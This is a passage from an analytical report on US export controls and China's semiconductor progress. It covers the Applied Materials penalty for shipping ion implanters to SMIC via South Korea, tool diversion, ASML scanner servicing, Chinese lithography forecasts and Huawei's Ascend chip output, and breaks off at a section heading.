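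The notice doesn't specify the tools, their value or when the companies bought them. If the tools were measuring machines, an area where Chinese toolmakers are weak, even a few could have helped SMIC improve its yield. If they were etching machines, SMIC might have been able to buy Chinese ones instead.

An Entity List decision also requires less evidence than a criminal conviction. A committee of officials from several departments decides by majority vote and needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company is acting against US interests. GMC and Jicun may well have done what BIS says, but the public cannot verify it.

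### Applied Materials' route through South Korea

The Applied Materials case is much better documented because investigators obtained the company's internal emails and the company admitted the conduct. It concerned ion implanters, which fabs use to form transistors.

Applied built the main parts of these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and normally shipped them directly to customers. In spring 2020, its trade compliance staff began discussing a different arrangement for customers they thought Washington might soon restrict, such as SMIC. On September 25, BIS told Applied that it needed a license to send SMIC this type of equipment. The next day, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea, according to BIS.

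Under the new arrangement, workers in Gloucester partly built each machine after SMIC ordered it. They sent the unfinished sections to South Korea, along with almost all the parts needed to complete them. An Applied subsidiary and a contractor finished and tested the equipment there, and Applied then shipped it to China. Some sections sat in storage in South Korea and received no work. SMIC was the only customer Applied supplied this way.

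Applied completed 54 of these shipments, worth about $118.5 million in total, between March 2021 and June 2022. BIS also counted two attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022, worth $3.9 million each. The 56 violations involved about $126 million of equipment.

Applied was still waiting for licenses to ship directly from Massachusetts, and it feared that foreign competitors would take its SMIC implanter business, which brought in $112 million to $150 million a year. SMIC wanted the machines quickly and told Applied's leaders that they were "the bottle neck" in expanding one of its Beijing companies, SMIC Northern. GMC and Jicun also bought tools for SMIC Northern, according to BIS.

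### Why BIS rejected the company's reasoning

Applied's trade staff thought the work in South Korea turned the implanters into foreign-made machines. They relied on "substantial transformation", a customs law concept under which a product can change its country of origin if enough work is done on it abroad. They focused their analysis mainly on hours of labor.

American-made machines stay under US export rules wherever they are, but foreign-made machines are usually exempt if their controlled American content is no more than 25 percent. Uncontrolled American parts don't count toward that limit, so a foreign-made machine can contain many of them and still be exempt. Applied believed its implanters qualified for this exemption.

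BIS replied that the export rules never mention substantial transformation. Production had started in the United States, for a known Chinese customer, and nearly every part, including the foreign ones, had passed through Gloucester. South Korea contributed labor and testing but almost no parts. In BIS's view, the machines were never foreign-made, so the 25 percent limit didn't apply.

The decision closes off final assembly abroad as a way around the Entity List. But an American company that designed a machine around foreign parts and built it entirely in a foreign factory could still argue that the machine isn't American.

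Accounts of Applied's motives differ. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says BIS cited "evidence of active evasion." The order itself describes the company's view of the law as a misunderstanding. Both descriptions fit the facts fairly well. Applied clearly wanted to keep supplying SMIC without waiting for licenses, and its staff seem to have convinced themselves that they had found a legal way to do so.

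In February 2026 Applied agreed to pay $252 million, twice the value of the goods. BIS (2026) describes this as the legal maximum and the second-highest penalty it has imposed. It says the compliance staff and senior executives responsible have left the company. BIS suspended a three-year ban on Applied's exports but can activate it if the company fails to pay or to complete two audits. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action, according to Arnold & Porter.

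The penalty equals about two years of Applied's implanter sales to SMIC, which is large enough to make another company hesitate. But it came more than three and a half years after the last shipment, so it did not slow SMIC at the time.

### How much the implanters helped SMIC

The implanters belonged to a legal category of less sensitive equipment and were not specialized for 5 nm production. Applied had shipped similar ones to SMIC without a license until September 2020. Six SMIC subsidiaries received implanters from Applied after the Entity List decision. One was SMIC South China, where the House Select Committee on the CCP says SMIC has its 7 nm lines. The order doesn't specify how many machines each subsidiary received.

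A shortage of even ordinary tools can limit a fab's output. Suppose each wafer needs 40 rounds of implantation, and each machine processes 80 wafers an hour at 60 percent utilization. In a 720-hour month, one machine could perform 34,560 rounds, and 54 machines could serve about 47,000 wafers (54 × 34,560 / 40). These inputs are illustrative, and different types of implanter aren't interchangeable, but the calculation shows how equipment worth $118.5 million could remove a bottleneck in a much more expensive production line.

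Without the illegal shipments, SMIC would probably have found other implanters eventually. Applied's managers thought foreign competitors could quickly supply most of what SMIC bought from the company. The shipments therefore probably saved SMIC months of delay, and perhaps the trouble of adapting its processes to different machines.

### Hua Hong and tools that change jobs

A tool can also end up making advanced chips without leaving its fab. In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent several American toolmakers letters telling them to stop certain shipments to two sites of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. The recipients were believed to include Applied Materials, Lam and KLA.

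One of the sites is Fab 6 in Shanghai, which officially makes 28 nm and 22 nm chips. Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, began developing a 7 nm process there in 2025 with support from SiCarrier. Huali planned to reach a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The other site, Fab 8a, was apparently still under construction.

If Fab 6 bought node-agnostic tools to make 28 nm chips, it could now use many of them to make 7 nm chips too. This is perhaps the hardest kind of diversion to detect, because the buyer, the address and the machine all stay the same. No public record shows how many American tools Fab 6 has repurposed this way. The letters, as Reuters describes them, restrict new shipments but not the tools already at the site.

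The planned capacity is small but useful. China can probably process 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, so another few thousand could increase that by 5 to 20 percent.

The letters took effect quickly because the department can send them without writing a new rule, but they bind only the companies that receive them. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who supports country-wide bans, told Reuters that the order would have to cover American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries "to have any effect." Hua Hong may also be able to replace American tools with Chinese or other foreign ones. FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute that favors tighter controls, notes that neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under trade sanctions at the time. It adds that ASML and Tokyo Electron had continued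 to service Chinese companies' machines or sell them key supplies.

### What became of the affiliates rule

BIS tried to curb the use of unlisted subsidiaries with its September 2025 rule on majority-owned affiliates, but suspended the rule after about six weeks. It most recently extended the suspension to January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links that extension to the trade truce between Washington and Beijing, so the rule's return may depend more on trade talks than on what Chinese fabs are doing.

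The rule would require American companies to get a license to supply any affiliate that SMIC's listed companies own at least half of. This would close a gap, because after the United States listed SMIC, Applied sought licenses to supply the listed SMIC affiliates but continued to supply the unlisted ones.

The rule would do much less about Huawei's network, because it extends restrictions from a listed company to the companies it owns, not to sister companies with the same owner. PXW was on the Entity List for two years before its sister companies SwaySure and PST, and the rule wouldn't have extended PXW's restrictions to them. The House Select Committee on the CCP says Chinese companies don't even need formal corporate ties to help each other evade controls. Ownership records therefore can't identify every company that might pass on a tool.

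### How diversion compares with ordinary purchases

The proven violations are tiny compared with the lawful purchases:

| Equipment | Value | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials' sales to SMIC, 2016–2020 | About $1.4 billion | Lawful, mostly without a license |
| Five toolmakers' sales to Chinese firms already on a US restricted list, 2024 | About $5 billion | Licensed, or no US license needed; no violation alleged |
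| Foreign tools for the Huawei-linked network, 2024 | $7.3 billion (estimate) | Mostly lawful when bought; later transfers suspected |
| Tools that GMC and Jicun acquired for SMIC | Not public | BIS says they lacked the required license |
| Applied Materials' shipments through South Korea, 2020–2022 | About $126 million | Admitted violations |

These figures cover different periods and partly overlap, so they can't be meaningfully added together. But the Applied case amounts to less than 2 percent of what the Huawei-linked network was expected to spend in one year. By the earlier estimate, all the tools for a 5 nm line producing 30,000 wafers a month might cost roughly $6 billion, and the Applied case is only about 2 percent of that.

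The suspected transfers could be much more important than the proven ones. No public evidence shows what share of the network's $7.3 billion went into tools that ended up making advanced logic chips. If it were a quarter, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be about $1.8 billion in one year, or nearly a third of the cost of a production line for such chips. The example shows only that undetected diversion could easily be ten times as large as the proven cases.

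### Does diversion bring 5 nm closer?

None of these cases involves an EUV scanner or an immersion scanner banned from all of China (the NXT:2000i and later models). GMC and Jicun acquired unspecified American equipment, which is very unlikely to have included ASML scanners because those are Dutch.

The NXT:1980i is a more plausible candidate for diversion because Chinese companies could buy it to make older chips. If some of these scanners are now in SMIC's advanced fabs, they let SMIC process more wafers but improve its precision little or not at all.

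Diversion could affect which node SMIC can reach mainly by bringing it the more accurate scanners from other Chinese fabs. If SMIC doesn't have enough of them, these transfers could help it run a 5 nm process with a usable yield. The government could encourage the transfers without any smuggling across the border, but they would be a one-time gain because China can't legally replace the scanners with new ones of the same quality.

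Diverted measuring, deposition or etching tools could also improve yield. But diversion has probably helped SMIC make advanced chips sooner and in larger numbers much more than it has helped SMIC reach a smaller node. Lawful sales had already brought the process knowledge and most of the necessary tools to China.

The public cases are a biased sample. Investigators could obtain emails from Applied, a large American company, but a Chinese intermediary that moves a machine between two fabs leaves much less evidence within reach of American officials. Investigations are also slow, so anything that began in 2025 or 2026 may not become public for years. The proven total is therefore a minimum, and the true figure could be many times higher.

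Apart from secondhand machines, the amount of diverted equipment from the five toolmakers can't exceed what they sold to fabs that were supposed to make older chips or memory, because every diverted tool must first appear in their sales. Most of that equipment is probably still being used for its stated purpose, since China's output of older chips has grown quickly while its advanced logic capacity had grown only a little by late 2025. If advanced fabs had been receiving huge numbers of diverted tools, they should have been making many more chips by then, unless poor yields or a shortage of some other tool was holding them back.

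## Whether the fabs could run and grow without foreign suppliers

If foreign companies stopped servicing their machines in China, SMIC could probably keep an advanced line running for several years by taking parts from other fabs' scanners. But China's fabs couldn't keep all of their roughly 350 immersion scanners running that way, and a Chinese company plans to build only about 25 new ones by the end of 2027. Chinese scanners that can replace ASML's at 7 nm are more likely to arrive in the 2030s than in this decade.

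### What keeps a scanner working

An immersion scanner moves a wafer under its lens at up to nearly a meter per second and has to place each pattern within a few nanometers of its target. Heat, vibration and wear all reduce that accuracy.

The light source wears out especially quickly. It is a laser that sends electrical discharges through a mixture of argon, fluorine and neon about 6,000 times a second. The discharges erode the electrodes and use up the fluorine, so technicians have to refresh the gas regularly and eventually replace the discharge chamber.

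By a rough calculation, a fab has to replace the laser's chamber about every 11 months if each chamber lasts 40 billion pulses (an illustrative figure). Exposing one field, the area a scanner prints at a time, takes about 0.05 seconds, or 300 pulses. With 100 fields per wafer and the 3,960 wafers a day assumed earlier for a well-run line, the laser fires about 119 million times a day.

Other parts last longer but are harder to copy. Deep ultraviolet light slowly damages the lenses. The hood that holds the water film in place can wear and leave behind droplets that cause defects. The stage that carries the wafer depends on sensors and control electronics that ASML designed to work together.

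A scanner can also become useless for advanced chips while it still runs. Engineers regularly use ASML's software to measure test patterns and correct the machine's alignment. If a scanner's overlay error starts at 1.6 nm and grows by 0.1 nm a month without proper calibration, it reaches 2.5 nm after nine months, which leaves no margin for the cuts in the projected N+4 process. The same machine could keep making 28 nm chips for much longer.

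ASML does much of this work itself. Its finance chief confirmed in July 2024 that it still had employees inside Chinese customers' fabs, according to TrendForce. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, reported in 2023 that ASML had 12 warehouses and more than 1,600 staff in China, along with training and maintenance centers.

### How long would the fleet last?

The most pessimistic prediction for China came in 2024, when the Dutch government was considering a ban on servicing ASML's tools there. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that ASML's advanced DUV machines in the country might stop working in 2025. The prediction has not been tested, because ASML kept servicing many of them.

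Scanners can last for decades with maintenance. Powers (2023), writing for ASML, reported that about 95 percent of the company's PAS 5500 scanners, some 1,800 machines, were still in use. ASML was already selling that series in the 1990s. But the fabs using these scanners had access to ASML's parts and refurbishment, and the chips they make on them tolerate much larger errors than 5-nanometer chips do.

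Chinese fabs could strip some scanners to keep others going. This can't make a part last longer, but it does let the government choose which fabs keep working. Take the laser chambers again, and assume that they are interchangeable and on average half worn. Each has about 5.5 months left, so 350 of them can provide 1,925 months of operation in total:

| Scanners kept running | What they could make | How long the chambers last |
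|---|---|---|
| 350 | Everything China makes now | 5.5 months on average |
| 43 | 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm | Nearly 4 years |
| 21 | 30,000 wafers a month at 5 nm | More than 7 years |

So the claim that lines would fail within months could hold for most of China's fabs but not for SMIC's best ones. However, the government would have to shut the other fabs immediately to save their chambers, and China would lose most of its memory chips and its 28 nm logic to protect a small number of advanced wafers.

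The real figures would differ. Fabs hold spare parts, and a Japanese or Chinese laser maker might supply new chambers, which would make the shutdowns unnecessary. But chambers are only one of many parts that wear out, and parts from one scanner don't always fit another. The newer models would be the hardest to keep running because China has fewer of them to strip for parts.

### Who would do the repairs?

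Chinese fabs already upgrade some older ASML lithography machines without ASML's help. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* summarizes a *Financial Times* report that SMIC and others have bought wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems on secondary markets. Some of the parts came from scanners dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated them.

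Export rules encourage this by allowing ASML to provide basic maintenance but restricting upgrades that would substantially improve a machine. The secondhand parts are good evidence that Chinese engineers can replace major components without ASML, but weaker evidence that they could maintain hundreds of scanners on their own, because dismantled machines are in limited supply and ASML was still available for routine work.

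@lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous lithography engineer, thinks a servicing ban such as the one in the Senate's MATCH Act would help China far more than hurt it. If ASML had to leave, the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna could take over its machines in China and copy them part by part. It could also collect the machines' operating data. ASML uses this data to improve its designs, and even the fabs can't see it today. In his view, access to that data would let a Chinese company build the scanners that export rules now keep out of China.

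This is a serious objection to a servicing ban, but it assumes that Aishengna could read data that ASML has kept from its own customers. Even without a ban, China could take some machines apart, and the AI Futures Project counts disassembly of imported scanners among the ways Chinese engineers might speed up their work. But a fab that depends on ASML for repairs has a good reason not to let a competitor open its scanners, and it would lose that reason once ASML stopped servicing them.

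### China's first immersion scanners

On July 27, 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

Two days later Reuters, citing one unnamed person, named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026), a story carried by The Straits Times. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, has 7 billion yuan of registered capital and belongs to two state-owned shareholders. The source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from two older lithography companies, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed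 toolmaker SiCarrier. Company records show that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, which supports at least the claim about Yuliangsheng.

The new scanner was probably developed from the prototype that SMIC began testing in 2025. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that some of its critical parts come from Japan. Late deliveries from suppliers have limited this year's output, and the machine trails ASML's on performance, reliability and build quality.

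Sources disagree about how far the program had progressed by the end of July. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says Aishengna had already delivered its first five systems and that fabs had begun validating them, while Reuters reported that the deliveries were expected later in the year. Neither Aishengna nor its three reported customers answered Reuters' questions. In September, TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) repeated the production plan but added no confirmation from the companies. No overlay figure, hourly output or chip made on the scanner seems to be public.

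Five machines is a small number to call "mass production." JP Morgan analysts wrote that having a "handful" of scanners does not mean they are fit for high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. Validation alone can take months for each production line.

### What the new scanners could do for a 5 nm line

The machine is meant for 28 nm chips. An immersion scanner can print even the finest layers of these chips in one exposure. In principle, a fab could use the machine for 7 nm chips with multi-patterning, but that requires good overlay (accurate alignment between exposures), and nobody outside the program knows whether the machine's overlay is good enough.

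The Chinese machine could still help an advanced line by printing the easy layers. A 5 nm chip has upper wiring layers that are coarse enough for a single exposure and tolerate larger alignment errors. Suppose 20 of a wafer's 100 immersion exposures are of this kind. On a line that starts 30,000 wafers a month, those exposures would occupy about five ASML scanners. If the Chinese machines are half as fast, ten could do the work, and SMIC could move the five ASML scanners to layers that need their accuracy.

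By that estimate, the 20 machines planned for 2027 could relieve two such lines if SMIC got all of them. The 25 scanners planned for 2026 and 2027 would be a useful but modest addition, equal to about 7 percent of the immersion scanners already in China. By comparison, ASML expects to ship 130 in 2026 alone and to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027.

China's record is another reason for caution. SMEE built a prototype 90 nm scanner in 2011 but, according to the AI Futures Project, has never sold it commercially. Chinese fabs preferred ASML's machines, which gave them better yields and processed more wafers. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that China's heavy state funding often ties up money in projects that have political backing but don't work technically.

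SMIC may be more patient than earlier customers, now that it can't buy new ASML scanners for its advanced lines. If it orders a second batch of Aishengna's scanners after using the first, that will be much better evidence of progress than another announcement.

### SMEE's machines are for coarser layers

SMEE exhibited models of two lithography systems at a Shanghai trade fair in November 2026. Both are dry rather than immersion systems, according to 21世纪经济报道's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026). The SSC800 uses krypton fluoride (KrF) light at a wavelength of 248 nm, and the SSB800 uses i-line light at 365 nm.

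In December 2025 a Chinese ministry announced a contract for an SMEE machine, the SSC800/10. It is not the company's long-awaited 28 nm scanner, though the "800" led some people to think it was. With a numerical aperture of 0.93, about the best for a dry KrF machine, and the same k₁ of 0.28 used earlier, it could print a pitch no finer than around 150 nm, while an immersion scanner can print 80 nm.

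SMEE says more than 90 percent of the machines' key parts are Chinese, that the machines are available for use more than 92 percent of the time, and that they have processed more than ten million wafers at leading Chinese logic and memory fabs. Reaching ten million wafers doesn't require many machines, since about nine scanners handling 3,000 wafers a day each could do it in a year. SMEE also says the machines match leading foreign ones in imaging but are still catching up in overlay and speed.

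These claims come from the manufacturer, but they are believable for this type of machine. They would be an advance, since Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, reports that SMEE's machines were thought capable of mass production only at 90 nm. Advanced chips also need dry scanners for their coarser layers, so SMEE can reduce China's dependence on imports without bringing it closer to making the wires in a 5 nm chip.

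DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) mentions packaging machines alongside the new scanners, but SMEE's claim of 90 percent local sourcing applies to the scanners used on wafers in a fab. SMEE moved its packaging business into a separate company, AMIES, in 2025.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype, finished in early 2025, fills nearly a whole factory floor. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip, and TrendForce still described it that way as of September 2026.

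The project is a Chinese government effort, apparently with extensive help from Huawei. Its engineers used parts from older ASML machines and from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, and bought other parts secondhand through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. Around 100 recent graduates take components apart and try to rebuild them. People involved told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees.

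An EUV machine needs very good mirrors as well as a light source. Even a good mirror reflects only about 70 percent of EUV light, and the light bounces about eleven times between the source and the wafer, so only about 2 percent gets through (0.7 to the 11th power). If the mirrors reflected 65 percent, less than 1 percent would arrive, and the source would have to be more than twice as bright to expose wafers at the same speed. The mirrors also have to be almost perfectly smooth, or the image blurs.

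The Chinese government wants the first working chips from its prototype EUV machine by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to Tom's Hardware. The AI Futures Project considers the prototype roughly comparable to the demonstration EUV machines ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008, though ASML's didn't depend on a competitor's used parts. TSMC didn't start making 5 nm chips with EUV until 2020.

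Researchers at Tsinghua University are also working on another way to make the light, using a particle accelerator instead of the usual method of firing a laser at droplets of tin. They have reportedly received money for a test site. The accelerator could eventually provide a brighter source, but it wouldn't provide the mirrors, stages or masks.

### Photoresist, optics and other tools

A fab with working scanners must still stop if it runs out of photoresist. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the resist for immersion scanners, according to Tom's Hardware, and most of the world's advanced resist comes from Japan. Stockpiling helps only briefly because resist usually expires within about a year. A Japanese ban on resist could therefore stop advanced production sooner than an end to scanner servicing would.

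China may need less time to copy an immersion resist than to copy a scanner. But a fab that switches resists has to adjust the exposure and etching for each layer and then check the effect on yield. Switching is particularly risky for the fine cuts in a 5 nm chip. Work on resist for EUV has barely begun in China.

Optics are the harder problem for scanner makers. Zeiss's lithography subsidiary works only with ASML on EUV, and ASML owns part of it. Many of China's optics suppliers grew out of research institutes and have much less experience making a part to the same standard hundreds of times. SMEE says it has Chinese lenses for its dry scanners, but an immersion lens has to gather a much wider cone of light with smaller errors, so SMEE's claim is only modest evidence about Aishengna's immersion machine.

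Chinese toolmakers are much stronger in etching and deposition. American suppliers provided about half of the equipment at YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, before the US restrictions of 2022. TrendForce reports that YMTC is now moving toward fabs equipped mostly with Chinese tools. Flash memory depends heavily on etching and deposition because its makers stack memory cells in hundreds of layers, so YMTC's shift is good evidence that Chinese tools can work in volume production. It's less clear that they can shape the spacers for a 5 nm logic chip.

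Goldman Sachs expects spending on wafer-making equipment in China to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028. This growth will give Chinese toolmakers plenty of chances to test and improve their machines, especially if foreign ones become harder to buy.

### When could Chinese machines take over?

Forecasts differ by a decade or more, partly because some predict when Chinese firms will build immersion scanners in volume, and others predict when they will build scanners that can make 7 nm chips in volume, a harder task.

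The investment bank UBS expects the first of these within two to five years of September 2026, and no Chinese EUV machine within ten years. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* explains that UBS's analysts looked at patents for light sources and lasers and judged that China is about where ASML was in 2004. ASML's EUV machines went into mass production 15 years after that, so at the same pace China would reach mass production in 2041. This method is weak because patents on lasers reveal little about lenses or stages, or about whether a machine works reliably in a fab.

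The AI Futures Project uses two methods to forecast when Chinese lithography machines will be used commercially at 7 nm. It judges that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembled an ASML machine from 2007. ASML took another eight years to release the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, and TSMC began 7 nm production three years after that. At the same pace, Yuliangsheng would release a comparable machine in 2033, and 7 nm production would begin in 2036. The second method starts from the early history of each industry and gives 2032 to 2038.

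For EUV, the project estimates 2037 to 2039 by comparing prototypes and 2038 to 2044 by comparing industries. All of these dates assume that China will take as long as ASML did. China could be faster, because ASML has already shown which approaches work and China can hire ASML's former staff, steal its designs and use better AI tools for research. But ASML had Zeiss as a supplier and TSMC as a partner, so China could also take longer.

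Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic. In March 2026 he predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The EUV prediction could come true without much effect on chip production, since ASML's own EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years.

A group of Chinese academics and industry executives has also proposed goals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. The goals include stable 14 nm production with Chinese tools and a trial 7 nm line that uses only Chinese tools.

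| Estimate | Immersion scanners | EUV scanners | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Fully Chinese by 2030 | Pre-commercial by 2030 | Rapid progress by Chinese toolmakers |
| Chinese academics and executives | Trial 7 nm line by 2030 | No date | A national effort succeeds |
| UBS (TNW) | High-volume production, 2028–2031 | Not before about 2036 | Patents reflect technical maturity |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale use at 7 nm, 2032–2038 | Large-scale use at 5 nm, 2037–2044 | China takes as long as ASML did |

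These estimates can be reconciled. Aishengna could be making dozens of 28 nm scanners a year by 2030, as UBS expects, even if SMIC has to wait until 2034 for one that can handle the critical layers of a 7 nm chip. Five unproven 28 nm machines don't contradict the AI Futures Project's forecast about large-scale production at 7 nm, though ChinaTechNews.com presents the July production news as an embarrassment for the project.

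@lithos_graphein thinks even 2030 is too early to expect Chinese-made versions of the immersion scanners that China can't import. He points out that Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's and still can't get them into advanced fabs. He argues that a local company will face the same obstacle as long as Chinese fabs can buy some ASML machines. This is a good reason to expect slow progress, but only while the present export rules remain in place.

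None of these forecasts gives a date for making 5 nm chips on Chinese immersion scanners, because the AI Futures Project assumes that 5 nm requires EUV. But if SMIC can make the projected N+4 process work on ASML's older scanners, it could also make it work on a Chinese machine that matched the NXT:1980i. In that case, the range of 2032 to 2038 for 7 nm is also a reasonable guess at the earliest date for 5 nm on Chinese scanners, with poor yields at first. Until then, any 5 nm chips SMIC makes will almost certainly depend on ASML scanners for their finest layers.

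## What 5-nanometer production would change for Chinese AI chips

A 5 nm process would let SMIC fit about 22 percent more transistors into an AI chip of the same size, and each calculation would probably take less energy. That would help Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, but until about 2028, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will probably limit China's AI computing power more than the process node does.

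### What a denser process is worth

The speed of an AI chip depends largely on how many arithmetic units it has and how fast they run. A denser process fits more units into the same area, or the same number into a smaller chip. It can also save energy by lowering a circuit's voltage and its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage). The energy a circuit uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. For illustration, if a new process cut capacitance by 10 percent and voltage by 5 percent, each operation would use about 19 percent less energy (0.9 × 0.95² = 0.81).

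The gain in area is easier to estimate. Moving a 600 mm² logic chip from N+3, at 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter, to the projected N+4, at 137.8 million, would shrink it to about 494 mm² at best. With the earlier yield formula, the results per wafer are:

| | N+3 | N+4, same defect density | N+4, more defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per wafer | 90 | 109 | 109 |
| Defects per cm² | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
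| Yield | 30% | 37% | 25% |
| Working chips per wafer | 27 | 41 | 27 |

If SMIC could hold defects at 0.2 per square centimeter, it would get 50 percent more working chips from each wafer, but that gain would disappear at about 0.28 defects per square centimeter.

The real margin is probably smaller, because memory cells and input/output circuits shrink less than logic. If 30 percent of the chip didn't shrink at all, SMIC would break even at about 0.25.

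A fab short of scanners can tolerate even fewer defects, because each 5 nm wafer needs more exposures. If SMIC's scanners could process only five-eighths as many wafers, as in the earlier example, it would make about 6 percent fewer working chips than before, even with defects at 0.2. It would have to cut defects to about 0.19 to match its previous output.

### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend processors differ by a factor of four. The US government estimated at most 200,000. SemiAnalysis called that figure "significantly off the mark" and estimated 805,000, of which 653,000 were the two-die 910C. Epoch AI estimates 800,000. The gap would be smaller if the government meant only processors with Chinese-made dies, because Huawei had a large stock of dies from TSMC.

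The 2.9 million dies from TSMC could have supplied all of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025, even if packaging ruined a fifth of them. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, so the two years' processors contained roughly 2 to 2.2 million dies. SMIC made some of the dies Huawei used, but the totals for those years are very weak evidence of what SMIC can produce. SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026.

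Huawei's plans for 2026, as Bloomberg reported them in September 2025, imply at most about a million Ascend processors. The company aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs, twice as many as in 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis' count. The plan also allowed for up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range, including some already in inventory, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Each 910C uses two dies, so the 910Cs would take 1.2 million of them and leave at most 400,000 for other processors.

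Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million processors. It worked this out from the memory available for each type:

| Processor | Memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. But the match is limited support for the estimate, because half of the estimate, the 750,000, also comes from a reported Huawei plan. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are speculative. It inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

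SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. It thought Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. The forecasts of total output differ mainly because Huawei put slower memory in half of its processors, an option SemiAnalysis had considered unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei may therefore have exceeded SemiAnalysis's unit forecast by making less capable processors.

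The 1.5 million processors have about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

### Huawei's roadmap barely depends on 5 nm

Huawei published a four-chip roadmap in September 2025 (Fortune, 2025). A year later, it moved up the 960, which had been due at the end of 2027. Huawei now plans to release a 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 970 and 980 should follow in 2028 and 2029, according to AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026).

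| Processor | Launch | Process for the logic dies |
|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2025 | TSMC 7 nm and SMIC N+2 |
| 950PR | Early 2026 | N+3 |
| 950DT | Planned for late 2026 | N+3 |
| 960DT and 960PR | Planned for 2027 | N+3 (Epoch AI) |
| 970 | Planned for 2028 | Probably N+4 (Epoch AI) |
| 980 | Planned for 2029 | Not public |

Epoch AI matched the 960 and 970 to processes before Huawei changed its schedule. The 960's new date is earlier, which makes N+3 even more likely for that chip because SMIC has less time to prepare a newer process.

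Huawei wants to double performance with each generation, so the 970 should be four times as fast as the 950. N+4 would provide a factor of about 1.2, and the remaining factor of 3.3 would have to come from bigger packages, more dies and better designs. If Huawei relied on silicon area alone, a 970 would need about 2,630 mm² of logic on N+4 or 3,200 mm² on N+3, compared with 800 mm² in a 950. If SMIC failed to deliver N+4, the 970 would be bigger and more expensive, but it would still be possible.

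The 970 sets a rough deadline for N+4. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three for similar processes at TSMC. To ship 970s in the last quarter of 2028, the original date, SMIC would have to start production wafers around the beginning of that year.

Huawei now says a 960 supernode, a system that links many processors to work as one, will have up to 4,096 processors instead of 15,488. SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026) quotes an expert who blames shortages of production capacity and HBM. Shortages may be the cause, but the size of one system is poor evidence of total output, because Huawei can sell more of the smaller systems. The reduction could also reflect the greater difficulty of building very large supernodes and keeping them running.

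### Why memory is the tighter limit

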